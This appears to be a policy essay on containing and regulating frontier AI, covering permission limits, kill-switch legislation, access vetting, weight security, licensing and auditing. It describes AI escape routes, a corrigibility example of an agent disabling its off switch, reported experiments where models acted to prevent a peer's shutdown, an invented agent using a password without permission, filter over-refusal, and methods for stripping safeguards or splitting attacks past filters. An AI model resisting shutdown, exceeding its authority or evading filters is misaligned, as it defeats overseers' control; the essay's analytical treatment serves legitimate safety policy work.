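When Microsoft published the draft code, it had not yet trained any model on it, and it plans to use a revised version from 2027. Even then, most of the rules will describe behaviour the company hopes to instil through training. In Suleyman's terms, this is closer to alignment than to containment, which requires something outside the model to enforce the rules.

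The code's principle of minimum privilege, which gives a model only the access it needs for its task, is well suited to such enforcement. Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent needs to read invoices and send payments, but not to add suppliers or open personnel files. The company could give it a bank account that allows payments of up to $1,000 to existing suppliers and closes on Friday evening. The bank's software would then reject any other payment, however the model behaved.

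How much extra work a limit creates depends on the job. If the company pays 2,000 invoices a month and 5% exceed the limit, somebody has to approve 100 payments by hand, which takes five hours at three minutes each. That is little work for protection against a large fraud. But an agent that repairs a computer network may need to take hundreds of unforeseen steps an hour, and it would be nearly useless if each one needed approval.

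A regulator could set stricter limits for more autonomous systems. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose a scale from 0 to 4:

- 0: the system only answers direct prompts.
- 1: it uses tools within a single turn, and a person confirms their use.
- 2: it carries out plans with several steps, and people check its work along the way.
- 3: it works for long periods with authority to act in the outside world.
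- 4: it can acquire resources, start other agents or change how it is deployed.

A rule might require expiring permissions at level 3 and closed environments at level 4. It would also have to limit groups of agents, because hundreds of agents with modest permissions can do a lot together. Microsoft has asked the public how its code should deal with such groups and where the code's language is too loose to evaluate, according to ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (2026).

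A narrow purpose is harder to enforce. Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* describes systems that are "problem-oriented and tend towards the domain specific". Microsoft's favourite example is a medical system that solved 85% of a set of difficult diagnostic cases, compared with about 20% for doctors, who had to work without reference books or colleagues. The system's purpose is narrow, but it achieved its best score by coordinating copies of o3, a general-purpose OpenAI model that can also write software and essays. The limits are in the program around the model, so anyone who bypasses that program can use all of the model's abilities.

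To check for this, an inspector could give the medical system tasks unrelated to medicine and see whether it can do them. Developers can also train a model on only one kind of data, which limits it more reliably but gives up the general knowledge that makes current models useful. Even a very narrow model can be dangerous, such as the small model that designs viruses.

For all these limits, the evidence should come from outside the model. Microsoft (2026) says existing security controls can observe much of what models do but cannot independently verify models' accounts of their own behaviour. An auditor should therefore rely on the bank's list of payments or the network's record of connections. The Stop Rogue AI Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler announced in September, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, write guidelines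 for this kind of checking. The guidelines would tell organisations how to track their agents, verify who built them and monitor what they do, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*.

### A duty to keep an off switch

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The bill would apply to a company that offers others an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing to develop and earned the company at least $500 million in the previous year. The company would have to be able to stop the model from running, cut off all users or particular accounts, and shut the whole system down. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would also have to consider milder steps, such as slowing the system, disabling one capability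 or moving customers to an earlier version.

After a serious incident, DHS could order the company to take any of these steps. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, warn its users and confirm that it had obeyed the order. DHS would then verify that it had, through an audit, an inspection or technical data. The company would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, but it would have to obey in the meantime. If DHS didn't answer within five days, the request would fail, though the company could still go to court.

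Defying an order could cost a developer up to $20 million a day. The imaginary developer with $800 million in annual revenue takes in about $2.2 million a day, so each day of defiance could cost it up to about nine days' revenue.

The bill might not have applied to the incident that inspired it. It covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", where red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach began inside a test, with an unreleased OpenAI model. DHS could argue that the exemption ended when the agents left the test environment, because the bill defines red-teaming as happening in a controlled environment. OpenAI could reply that the incident still counted as "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define. Congress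 could solve the problem by exempting only behaviour that stays inside the test environment.

The bill also lets DHS give an emergency order only after it has determined that an incident "has occurred". Incidents include a system hiding its capabilities from a monitor or interfering with an order to shut it down, so DHS could act before anyone was hurt. But it could not order a shutdown merely because tests had shown that a model was becoming dangerous.

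Thierer doubts that the government could use such a law quickly enough to stop a cyberattack. He also fears that companies would meet the legal standard and then stop competing on safety, which would create "a sort of false baseline of safety". His doubt about speed is a strong objection to the emergency orders, since an attack may be over before officials from three departments finish consulting each other. It is a weaker objection to the duty to maintain a switch, which the company can use without waiting for an order. Companies could stop competing on safety under any minimum standard, though a company without a working switch cannot compete on this aspect of safety.

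The best evidence that an off switch works would be an unannounced drill. An inspector picks a model and a time, the staff shut the model down, and the inspector measures how long it takes every copy to stop. To pass, the company needs a complete list of the computers that run the model, including cloud providers' computers. The drill would also show what a real shutdown would disrupt. If a hospital depends on the model to schedule operations, it needs a backup, which somebody has to pay for and test. The inspector could begin with models that have few customers, and move customers of the other models to a backup before stopping those models.

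The House Homeland Security Committee still had the bill in late November. Lieu, who will join the Democratic leadership in January, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

### Limits on who may use a capability

A developer can also offer the same model to different people on different terms. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which can find and exploit unknown security flaws on its own, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*. Attackers and defenders both want this skill. At launch OpenAI let users ask for defensive help, such as a code review, but blocked them from creating exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw). Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that OpenAI planned to give trusted users more advanced functions later. Only a small group of testers,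 including the U.S. government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, had full access to the model's cyber capabilities. OpenAI declined to tell Fortune (2026) which organisations these were.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) explains that the trusted users belong to a programme called Daybreak, which has two access levels. Applicants tell OpenAI about their organisation and their planned defensive work, and provide information to help it verify them. The company then considers the risk, the intended use and how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity in general before deciding whether to approve them.

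OpenAI expanded the programme in August partly because its ordinary safeguards were hindering cyber defenders. The leading AI models often refused many defenders' requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

When attackers are rare, it is hard for a filter to stop most of them without also refusing many legitimate requests. Suppose users send a million requests about hacking, and one in a thousand comes from an attacker. A filter refuses 95% of the attackers' requests and 5% of everyone else's. It stops 950 dangerous requests but also refuses 49,950 legitimate ones, so about 98% of its refusals are mistakes. If vetting moves four fifths of the legitimate requests to a less restricted model, the mistakes fall to about 10,000, and the public filter can stay as strict as before. But an attacker who passes the vetting gets a much better tool,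 so the developer has to keep monitoring approved accounts.

A rule could require developers to verify the identity of anyone who uses an AI system's most dangerous functions, record what they do and cut off anyone who abuses their access. Inspectors could test the identity checks by applying with false credentials. They could also send the public version a mixture of harmful and legitimate requests, then publish how often it answers the harmful ones and how often it refuses the legitimate ones. If they published only the first rate, developers would have a reason to make the system refuse almost everything.

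Restricting access causes problems besides mistaken refusals. Astra's gradual release frustrated users, and Altman apologised for it. A small hospital without security staff may struggle to qualify for a programme like Daybreak, though it may need the help more than a bank does. OpenAI also has a conflict of interest, because it decides for itself which defenders to trust and regards sales to them as a critical source of revenue.

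Toh and Jain would leave such decisions to public authorities. Under their proposal, a national AI safety institute or a similar independent body would assign each AI system to one of three access levels:

| Access level | Intended users | Conditions | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Students, teachers and the public | Anonymous use is acceptable | Public |
| Exploration | Researchers, developers and businesses | Identity checks and records, stricter for more capable systems | Public or restricted |
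| Frontier | Vetted organisations with a legitimate need | Full records; the operator can withdraw access | Not public |

The authority would assess a system's capability, its autonomy, the field in which people use it, and its declared purpose and safety record. The strictest result would set the system's level. A university's virus-design model might belong at the second level for capability and the first for autonomy, but its use in biological design would put it at the third. A developer therefore couldn't avoid the controls by calling a powerful system educational.

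But taking the strictest result also makes overly high ratings more likely. If each of the four assessments had an independent 10% chance of rating a harmless system too high, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.9^4, or about 34%. Developers would therefore need a quick way to appeal.

Toh and Jain did no experiments, so their scheme is best read as a sensible outline that still needs testing. Their graphs are illustrations. They use equations to express the idea that access should narrow as capability, autonomy and possible harm increase, but they don't explain how to measure these things or how fast access should narrow. The evidence they cite is mostly other researchers' work from 2023 on removing safeguards from open-weight models. It supports keeping the weights of dangerous models private, but it doesn't show that three levels are better than two or five, or that officials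 could assign systems to them consistently.

### Protecting the weights from theft

A thief who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer's filters, identity checks or off switch. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of the largest Llama 3.1 model take up 810 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND described 38 ways to attack a developer's security and defined five levels of protection. The lowest level stops amateurs, the middle one should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, and the highest should withstand a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states. A regulator could choose the level according to what the model can do. A model that can break into power grids should be safe from foreign intelligence services, while one that writes slightly better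 advertisements needs no more protection than other trade secrets.

Companies can do much of this with ordinary measures. They can keep few copies, give few people access to them, and require two employees to approve any transfer. They can also limit how much data may leave the computers that hold the weights. Over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, a thief could send 810 gigabytes of weights in 1.8 hours. Capping outgoing data at 10 megabits per second would stretch that to seven and a half days, giving security staff much more time to notice. The cap still allows about 300,000 tokens of text per second, which is plenty for a model in internal testing but far too little for the most popular chatbots, so public services need other protection.

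These measures also make it harder for a model to copy itself. The AI Kill Switch Act counts a system gaining unauthorised access to its own weights as a loss of control.

California already requires large developers to explain how they secure unreleased weights, but it lets them choose the level of security. To check a stricter standard, a regulator could hire specialists to attempt a theft and require the developer to fix any weaknesses they found. The specialists' report should stay confidential because real thieves could use it as a guide. The main drawback of stricter security is that it hinders research. Scientists work more slowly if they need permission to use a model, and outside safety researchers may not get access at all. A developer could reduce this problem by letting outside researchers work on its premises, on machines from which they cannot copy the weights.

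### Systems more capable than their overseers

Many alignment researchers doubt that such limits would contain a system much more capable than the people who designed the limits. Designers can block only the escape routes they think of, and a more capable system may find others, such as persuading an employee to help it. Small risks also add up. If one test run in 10,000 leads to an escape, a developer that makes 100,000 runs should expect about ten escapes.

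An AI system can resist shutdown even without a survival instinct. Suppose it acts to get the highest expected score, and it gets 100 points for finishing a task and none if someone stops it first. If there is a 10% chance that someone will use the off switch, its expected score is 90 if it leaves the switch alone and 100 if it disables it. The developer could also award 100 points for being stopped, but then the system has no reason to keep the switch working. At 110 points, it would score higher by provoking people into stopping it. Nate Soares and colleagues examined this problem in *Corrigibility* (2015) and found no fully satisfactory solution.

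Current language models don't simply maximise a score like this, but some have resisted shutdown in experiments. Fortune (2026) reports that all seven models tested in one working paper acted to prevent another model from being shut down.

Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues argued in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021) that complete containment is impossible even in theory. They relied on a result from computer science that no program can determine, for every other program, whether it will finish running. A program could run some other code and then do harm if that code finishes. Anyone who could always predict whether such programs will do harm could also predict whether any code finishes, which is impossible. This rules out a perfect detector of harmful programs, but it doesn't mean that every system will escape. An engineer can also refuse to run any program that she cannot verify.

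The more serious objection is practical, because a completely sealed system would be safe but useless. To be useful, a system has to affect the world somehow, if only by giving advice that people follow. Limits on autonomy and access are therefore likely to become less reliable as capability grows, and regulators shouldn't assume that a barrier that contained one model will contain its successor. Before giving a new model more freedom, a developer should have to show that the barriers withstand attacks by skilled people and by the strongest models available.

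That may not be enough for a system far beyond human ability, which is why some people want a ceiling on capability itself. Toh and Jain add a ceiling to their access levels, and nobody should build or use a system above it under any conditions. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill in September that would ban superintelligent AI, as well as systems with dangerous capabilities such as the ability to subvert shutdown commands. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison. But whether a system can subvert shutdown also depends on how well the off switch is protected. Even a mediocre model could defeat a badly protected switch, so the regulator would have to specify which switch a model must be unable to defeat.

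### Models with public weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot enforce these limits on the copies, and nobody has to test the altered versions that other people publish. The AI Kill Switch Act would probably not cover a developer that only offers its weights for download, because the bill applies to companies that provide access through a hosted service or something similar.

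Safeguards built into a model may be easy to remove. Toh and Jain cite a 2023 experiment in which Simon Lermen and colleagues removed the safety training from a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters for less than $200. Other researchers achieved something similar with about a hundred training examples. Another team removed the protections of GPT-4, whose weights are private, through a service that let customers fine-tune it, though OpenAI could detect that abuse and close the account.

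These experiments involved old models and safeguards that developers add late in training. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues left dangerous biological knowledge out of the training data from the start. Their models resisted relearning it during 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text. That is a much better result, but the models could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, and a determined attacker could train them for longer. The method suits biology better than hacking, because the knowledge needed to attack software is largely the same as the knowledge needed to write it.

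Open weights also have benefits. Hospitals can run models without sending patients' data to another company, researchers can examine them closely, and speakers of neglected languages can adapt them. In 2024 the U.S. National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions, and recommended that the government develop the capacity to monitor the risks. Models have become much more capable since then, especially at hacking, so the conclusion should be reconsidered for the strongest ones, though it still seems right for most of the rest.

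Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, so the model has to be tested first. A rule could require the developer of a very capable model to let evaluators strip its safeguards, retrain it, and measure what the altered version can do. If the altered version is no more dangerous than models that are already public, the developer can publish the weights. If it gives real help with a pathogen or an attack on a power grid, the developer should keep the weights private and offer access through its own servers.

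Toh and Jain admit that weights will leak and that some developers will publish regardless, so they expect at best that dangerous models will become public less often. A government should therefore make sure defenders get access first.

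## Licensing developers, models and auditors

Neither the United States nor the European Union requires developers to get permission before they train or release a frontier model. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines the alternative, approval regulation, in which a company must show through testing and analysis that its product is safe before developing or selling it.

A licence requirement means that the developer has to show that a model is safe before selling it, rather than the government having to show that it is dangerous. This matters most when the evidence is unclear, because a doubtful model that would otherwise go on sale stays in the laboratory.

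Governments have often acted only after a disaster. Mark and Scher give the example of the Federal Aviation Administration, which Congress created after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. They want the government to act earlier on AI because people might never recover from losing control of a very capable system. But officials acting early would have to guess which AI failures matter most, without the kind of evidence that aviation officials had from wreckage.

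### What applicants prove in other industries

Mark and Scher suggest three American agencies as models: the FAA, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

| Product | What the applicant must show | How the regulator knows | Accepted failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft design | The design meets every safety rule that applies | It reviews calculations and flight tests, and delegates many checks to the maker's staff | 10^-9 per hour for critical functions |
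| Drug | The drug works and its benefits outweigh its risks | It analyses the trial data again and inspects trial sites | No fixed rate; it depends on the disease |
| Nuclear reactor | The site, design and operator can prevent accidents and limit the damage | It reviews a safety analysis and stations inspectors at the plant | A benchmark of one damaged core per 10,000 years of operation |

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) gives the aviation figure. Nobody can test it directly, since one aircraft would have to fly for about 114,000 years to log a billion hours. Engineers instead multiply the failure rates of separate systems. If three systems each fail once in 1,000 hours, and the aircraft crashes only if all three fail in the same hour, the chance of a crash in any given hour is 10^-3 × 10^-3 × 10^-3, or 10^-9. This works only if the failures are independent. If all three systems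 share a power supply that fails once in 100,000 hours, a crash is about 10,000 times more likely than calculated.

The regulator also has to catch the applicant's mistakes. Flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX could push the nose down because of one faulty sensor, and Boeing overestimated how well pilots would cope. The FAA had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

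Mark and Scher like the FDA's staged process for drugs because a similar process for AI would let officials follow a model through its development, which makes later surprises less likely. A drug company must submit its plans to the FDA before it tests a new drug on people, and the FDA has 30 days to object. Trials start with a few dozen volunteers and may grow to thousands of patients, but even large trials can miss rare harms. If a side effect occurs in one patient in 10,000, a trial with 3,000 patients has a 74% chance of seeing no cases. The FDA therefore keeps monitoring drugs after approval.

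A reactor builder traditionally needs a construction permit and later an operating licence. The NRC also requires features that prevent accidents. Mark and Scher think this requirement applies directly to AI, where the equivalents are disconnecting computers from outside networks and protecting model weights from theft.

### Accepted failure rates for AI

AI has no equivalent of the aviation figure. Levy and Perl compared the rules in the European Union, China and the United States and found that none sets a numerical limit on acceptable risk. They propose certifying systems in two stages. A public authority first sets the highest acceptable probability of failure and the range of inputs it applies to. Statisticians then run the system on many slightly altered inputs and calculate an upper limit for its real failure rate, without needing to see inside it. On networks of about 300 neurons,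 where researchers could also calculate the exact answer, the estimates were off by less than 1%.

Separating these stages is a good idea because how much risk the public should bear is a political question, and testers shouldn't settle it by choosing a convenient pass mark.

The number of tests limits how low the accepted failure rate can be. If a system passes all n random tests, statisticians can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3 / n. To show a rate below one in a million, a developer needs 3 million tests, which cost $300,000 at ten cents each. To match aviation's one in a billion, it needs 3 billion tests, which cost $300 million.

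A larger problem is that Levy and Perl's method treats failures as random accidents and excludes deliberate attacks. An attacker who wants help with a virus will keep rewording the question. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding within 100 attempts and a 99% chance within 500. Levy and Perl cite research in which trivial formatting changes switched leading language models between refusing and answering harmful requests 5% to 20% of the time. Developers also can't multiply the failure rates of several filters to get their combined failure rate, because a trick that gets past one filter often gets past the next.

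A licensing authority could therefore set failure rates for ordinary mistakes, such as an agent paying the wrong supplier, but would need a different standard for misuse. It could require, for example, that a skilled team try for 300 hours without getting dangerous help from the model. This standard is much cruder than the one for aircraft, but testers can apply it today.

### Licensing the training run, the release or the company

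A training licence is the only kind that can stop a dangerous model from existing. It also covers accidents before release, such as the attack on Hugging Face. But the regulator can't test a model that doesn't exist yet, so it has to rely on forecasts, the results of smaller models and the security of the building. In effect, it is judging whether the developer could contain whatever model the training produces.

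A licence for release is based on far better evidence, because testers can use the finished model. But it comes too late to prevent theft or an escape during testing. It also gives developers a reason to keep their strongest models for internal use, where they may speed up the development of stronger ones without outside review.

Release licences are hardest on developers who publish their weights. These developers can't withdraw a model after release, so the regulator has to be stricter with them, and they often earn too little to pay for a long application. A government could test their models free of charge and exempt small models. One approval could also cover everyone who downloads the model, unless they make it substantially more capable. The regulator would still refuse some developers of very capable models, and it should if publishing the weights would be dangerous.

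A licence for the company covers its security, management and internal use of AI, much as a banking licence covers more than one loan. It allows the company to release minor updates quickly. But a well-run company can still produce a dangerous model. And if hospitals and banks depended on the company's products, withdrawing its licence would be so disruptive that officials might never dare to do it.

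All three kinds of license protect established companies to some degree. A $20 million application would take 2.5% of the annual revenue of a developer that earns $800 million, but 40% for one that earns $50 million. Large companies also help write the technical standards, and they naturally describe their own methods. In nuclear power, the NRC approved no construction of new reactors between 1978 and 2012, while existing plants kept running. High costs and the accident at Three Mile Island explain much of that gap, but strict licensing still meant that old designs faced little competition from newer and possibly safer ones.

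Defenders of licensing usually reply that thresholds exempt small companies. The exemption helps start-ups only until they develop something that needs a licence. After that, firm deadlines, lower fees for smaller applicants, and a rule that applicants may prove safety by any sound method would help more.

A regulator could combine three measures by licensing companies whose models pose severe risks, requiring notice of large training runs, and approving each major release separately.

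### One application from start to finish

Suppose the developer with $800 million in revenue and a data centre in Texas already has a company licence. It now wants to release an agent that writes software for days without supervision and can find security flaws. The regulator, its deadlines and the test results in this example are invented.

The application describes the model's training, the tools it can use, the intended customers and the company's own use of it. Officials have ten days to say whether anything is missing. They then have 90 days to decide, so they can't reject the model by never answering.

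The most important document is the safety case. Its main claim is that the public version will not materially help an unskilled person break into a hospital or a power grid. Three smaller claims support it: a filter refuses harmful requests, monitors catch abusers within an hour, and staff can stop the model within fifteen minutes. The developer provides evidence for each. For the filter, it reports that the model answered 40 of 10,000 harmful requests.

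A government laboratory and an outside auditor then test the model for six weeks, with and without its safeguards. They notice that every harmful request in the developer's test was for the whole attack at once. When they split attacks into small, innocent-looking steps, 900 of 5,000 attempts (18%) succeed. In a long test, the agent also finds a password in a log file and uses it without permission.

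Critics doubt that governments have enough people who could discover such things. The shortage is real, but the regulator would need few specialists. If it gets 20 applications a year and each takes 15 specialists two months, it needs 50 full-time specialists. At $400,000 each, they would cost $20 million a year, which licence fees could easily cover. The law would have to let the regulator pay more than ordinary government salaries. The regulator could also borrow staff from universities and auditors, as long as it employs enough experts of its own to recognise bad work.

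On day 85 the regulator refuses the licence. In its written reasons, it names the two defects and explains what evidence would show that the developer has fixed them. The first undermines the safety case because the filter examined one request at a time. The second shows that the agent doesn't stay within its authority. The regulator doesn't cite a general fear of powerful AI, because the developer could neither fix that nor challenge it in court. The developer may keep using the model in a closed environment.

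Two months later the developer applies again. It has added a monitor that reads whole sessions and has moved passwords out of the agent's reach. Now 25 of 5,000 split attacks (0.5%) succeed, and each one takes an expert about twelve hours. The regulator grants a one-year licence with conditions. Only verified organisations may use the security functions. The developer must report serious incidents within 72 hours, and it must apply again before it gives the agent new tools or substantially improves its hacking skills through further training.

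During that year, the regulator makes unannounced test purchases and receives automatic records of how often the safeguards trigger. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors state the assumptions behind their findings and that the findings expire when an assumption no longer holds, because a change to a model or its software can make an audit misleading within days. A fixed yearly review would miss most of these changes.

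In the fifth month, criminals learn to disguise their attacks as routine maintenance. The regulator suspends the agent's security functions for 14 days but leaves the rest alone, so customers who use it only to write software can keep working. The developer appeals to a panel of experts who had no part in the decision, and then to a court if it loses. The suspension stays in force during the appeal. The court examines whether the regulator followed the law and had evidence for its decision, but doesn't test the model. The developer fixes the fault on the eleventh day, and the regulator lifts the suspension.

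If the new agent would earn $200 million a year, a six-month delay would cost the developer about $100 million in sales. That puts strong pressure on officials to approve it, but it's also a good reason to give them more staff. Mark and Scher fear that administrative procedures will be too slow for AI, and see this as the main obstacle to approval regulation.

### Current American proposals by legal force

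The proposals under discussion in the United States range from criminal penalties to a promise that nobody can enforce:

| Measure | What it would make compulsory | What officials could do |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A charter for the company and approval for each advanced model | Refuse permission and disable systems; violators risk prison |
| Senate draft of September 2026 | Designing models to prevent catastrophic risks | Block a release |
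| FRONTIER Act | Audits of the largest developers by licensed auditors | Suspend development if a catastrophe is imminent |
| S. 2938 | Federal testing before deployment | Seek fines of at least $1 million a day |
| California's AB 1405, 2025 version | Registration for certain AI auditors | Keep a public register and receive complaints |
| California's SB 813, as introduced | Nothing; developers could choose certification | Appoint and supervise private certifiers |
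| White House Accord | Nothing | Nothing |

#### Charters and approvals

Press accounts give different dates for the ban bill because Sanders and Casar announced it on 3 September (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*) but introduced it on 23 September. The bill is H.R. 10538 in the House. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, shortens its name to the Ban Superintelligence Act.

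The bill would immediately pause work on AI systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). Any company that builds or sells advanced AI would then need a charter from the department. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, each model would also need approval before deployment, and officials could order a company to modify a system, disconnect it from the internet or disable it.

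Charter holders would have to give the department full access to their data centres and digital infrastructure. A company that broke the rules could lose its authorisation and its assets, and Wilkins reports that individual employees could be banned from the industry for ten years. Wilkins also reports that the department's secretary could adjust the definition of advanced AI as the technology changed.

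The condition for ending the pause is weak. Government departments are rarely fully staffed, and a president who wanted the pause to continue could leave posts empty. A president who disliked the law could fill the department with people who approve everything. A better bill would set a date by which the department had to accept applications, and would protect its experts from dismissal for unwelcome findings.

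The definition of superintelligence is an even bigger problem, because the bill would permanently ban such systems instead of licensing them. Stan describes one part of the definition as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's own summary of the bill, sets a lower bar. It includes systems that match human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. Current frontier models arguably match people at a broad range of tasks already. If a court agreed, the most capable models would be illegal and the department would have little left to license.

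The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* quotes two supporters of the bill whose own work it would restrict, an OpenAI safety researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer. The bill had little chance in the Republican Congress. After the midterm elections, Wilkins reported that it was gaining support, but that it was unclear whether more moderate Democrats would back it.

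#### Powers to block or suspend

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a less drastic bill. Developers would have a duty to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge those decisions in federal court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) takes these terms from a Reuters report based on Senate aides and other unnamed sources, and notes that nobody had published the bill's text by mid-September.

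Such a power differs from a licence because a release goes ahead unless officials act. They can act only if they know about the model in time, so the bill also needs to require developers to notify the government and let it test the model. The negotiators disagree about who should run the tests. Klobuchar insists that developers work with government experts.

The FRONTIER Act would not require approval for models either. It would license the auditors and let the government suspend development if a catastrophic risk were imminent. This power could be used earlier than the Senate draft's, since it could stop a training run or internal use. But "imminent" is a demanding condition. If tests showed that a model could design a dangerous virus, but nobody had tried to use it that way, a developer's lawyers could argue that the danger, though serious, wasn't imminent. Officials would have an easier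 case with an ordinary release licence, because they could refuse it on the test results alone.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed S. 2938 in 2025. According to Congress Docket, the bill would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy, with classified tests and simulated attacks, for the most advanced systems. Under the text on Congress.wiki, nobody could deploy such a system without taking part as required. Developers would have to take the tests but not pass them, so a company could still release a model that performed very badly. Officials would at least learn what the model could do and could warn others.

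All the federal bills lapse with the current Congress on 3 January.

#### The White House Accord

The largest companies have signed only the weakest of these measures, the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September. According to Mondaq, the accord has four layers. A company monitors the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and use. An internal team checks whether those controls work, and an external auditor checks them again. An independent committee of the board reads both sets of reports and makes sure that managers fix any problems.

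Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no penalties and no agency supervises it. A former official of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which negotiates binding security agreements with companies, examined the accord's wording in *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* (Homeland Security News Wire). The signatories "believe" that each company "should" adopt the controls, words that any government lawyer would strike from a real agreement. They use "will" only when they promise to meet regularly and work on standards.

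By law, the committee's own agreements must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The accord fails at least the last test, because a company can ignore it without consequences. It is also hard to verify, since companies don't have to publish their audits. A company that advertised an independent audit it never had might still break consumer protection law, but that law doesn't require companies to commission audits.

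The accord is more useful as a draft for legislation. Its signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", so they would find it awkward to oppose a law with the same four layers. Another voluntary scheme could supply some of the testing. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that Trump signed an executive order in June letting developers share models with the government before release.

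### Who audits the auditors

A government that relies on private auditors can use their expertise, but the auditors have conflicts of interest because a company usually chooses its auditor, pays it and decides whether to rehire it. Mondaq notes that the White House Accord does not resolve this problem because it sets no standards for auditors' qualifications, independence or methods.

Financial auditing shows how badly this can go. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for consulting and other work. Enron, which had kept false accounts for years, collapsed in 2001. In 2002 Congress set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which registers and inspects the auditors of public companies and can bar them from the work.

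Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, a non-profit body that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. The government would have the final say on its standards. Auditors would have to disclose financial ties to developers, and there would be a waiting period for moving between auditing and working for a developer. Standard contracts would make it harder for companies to shop around for a lenient auditor.

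Brundage and colleagues also want alternatives to having companies pay their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, provides good evidence that such alternatives can work. It reports an experiment with 473 factories in Gujarat, India. Factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and many auditors reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

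Pollution is much easier to remeasure than an AI model's safety, so the effect might be smaller for AI. Random assignment would still remove the reward for leniency. Developers could pay into a common fund, and the regulator could pick an auditor at random from those with the right skills and no ties to the developer.

Even an honest auditor can vouch only for what it has seen. Brundage and colleagues define four assurance levels and recommend that the companies closest to the state of the art soon reach the second. At the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. The second level gives them more access to confidential information and includes a review of the whole company. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. A regulator should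 therefore test important claims itself and state the assurance level on the licence.

California has considered two ways to supervise private reviewers. The 2025 version of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 would have made auditors register with the state before carrying out AI audits required by state law. Registration would show who does the audits, but incompetent auditors could register too. State Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the attorney general appoint private bodies to certify AI models. Developers of certified models would have had a defence if sued for injuries. That defence would reward developers for seeking certification, but it could leave victims without compensation if a certifier made a mistake. Certifiers might also compete for customers by asking fewer questions.

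Newsom signed an executive order in September to speed up a California law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies, the Los Angeles Times reports. The state may therefore have a working system of outside review before Congress agrees on one.

### Constitutional limits

Developers could challenge a licensing law in American courts as a restriction of free speech. The outcome would depend largely on whether a model counts as speech. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms researchers write and the text people create with a language model, but not the model's weights.

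The main precedent for treating model weights as speech dates from the 1990s dispute over encryption. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, sued the government because he needed a licence to publish an encryption program he had written. A federal court agreed with him that source code, which programmers can read, is speech. The appeals court distinguished it from object code, which only instructs a machine. Weights are closer to object code, since people don't read those billions of numbers to learn what the developer thinks. But the case never reached the Supreme Court and binds no one, so a licensing law would still carry some legal risk.

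If courts did treat the release of a model as speech, a licence would be a prior restraint, a requirement to get the government's permission before speaking. Mark and Scher still expect courts to accept a licence with good procedural safeguards. The Supreme Court described such safeguards in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), when it struck down Maryland's film licensing system. The Court said that officials must decide quickly, a court must review refusals promptly, and the censor must prove that a film is unlawful.

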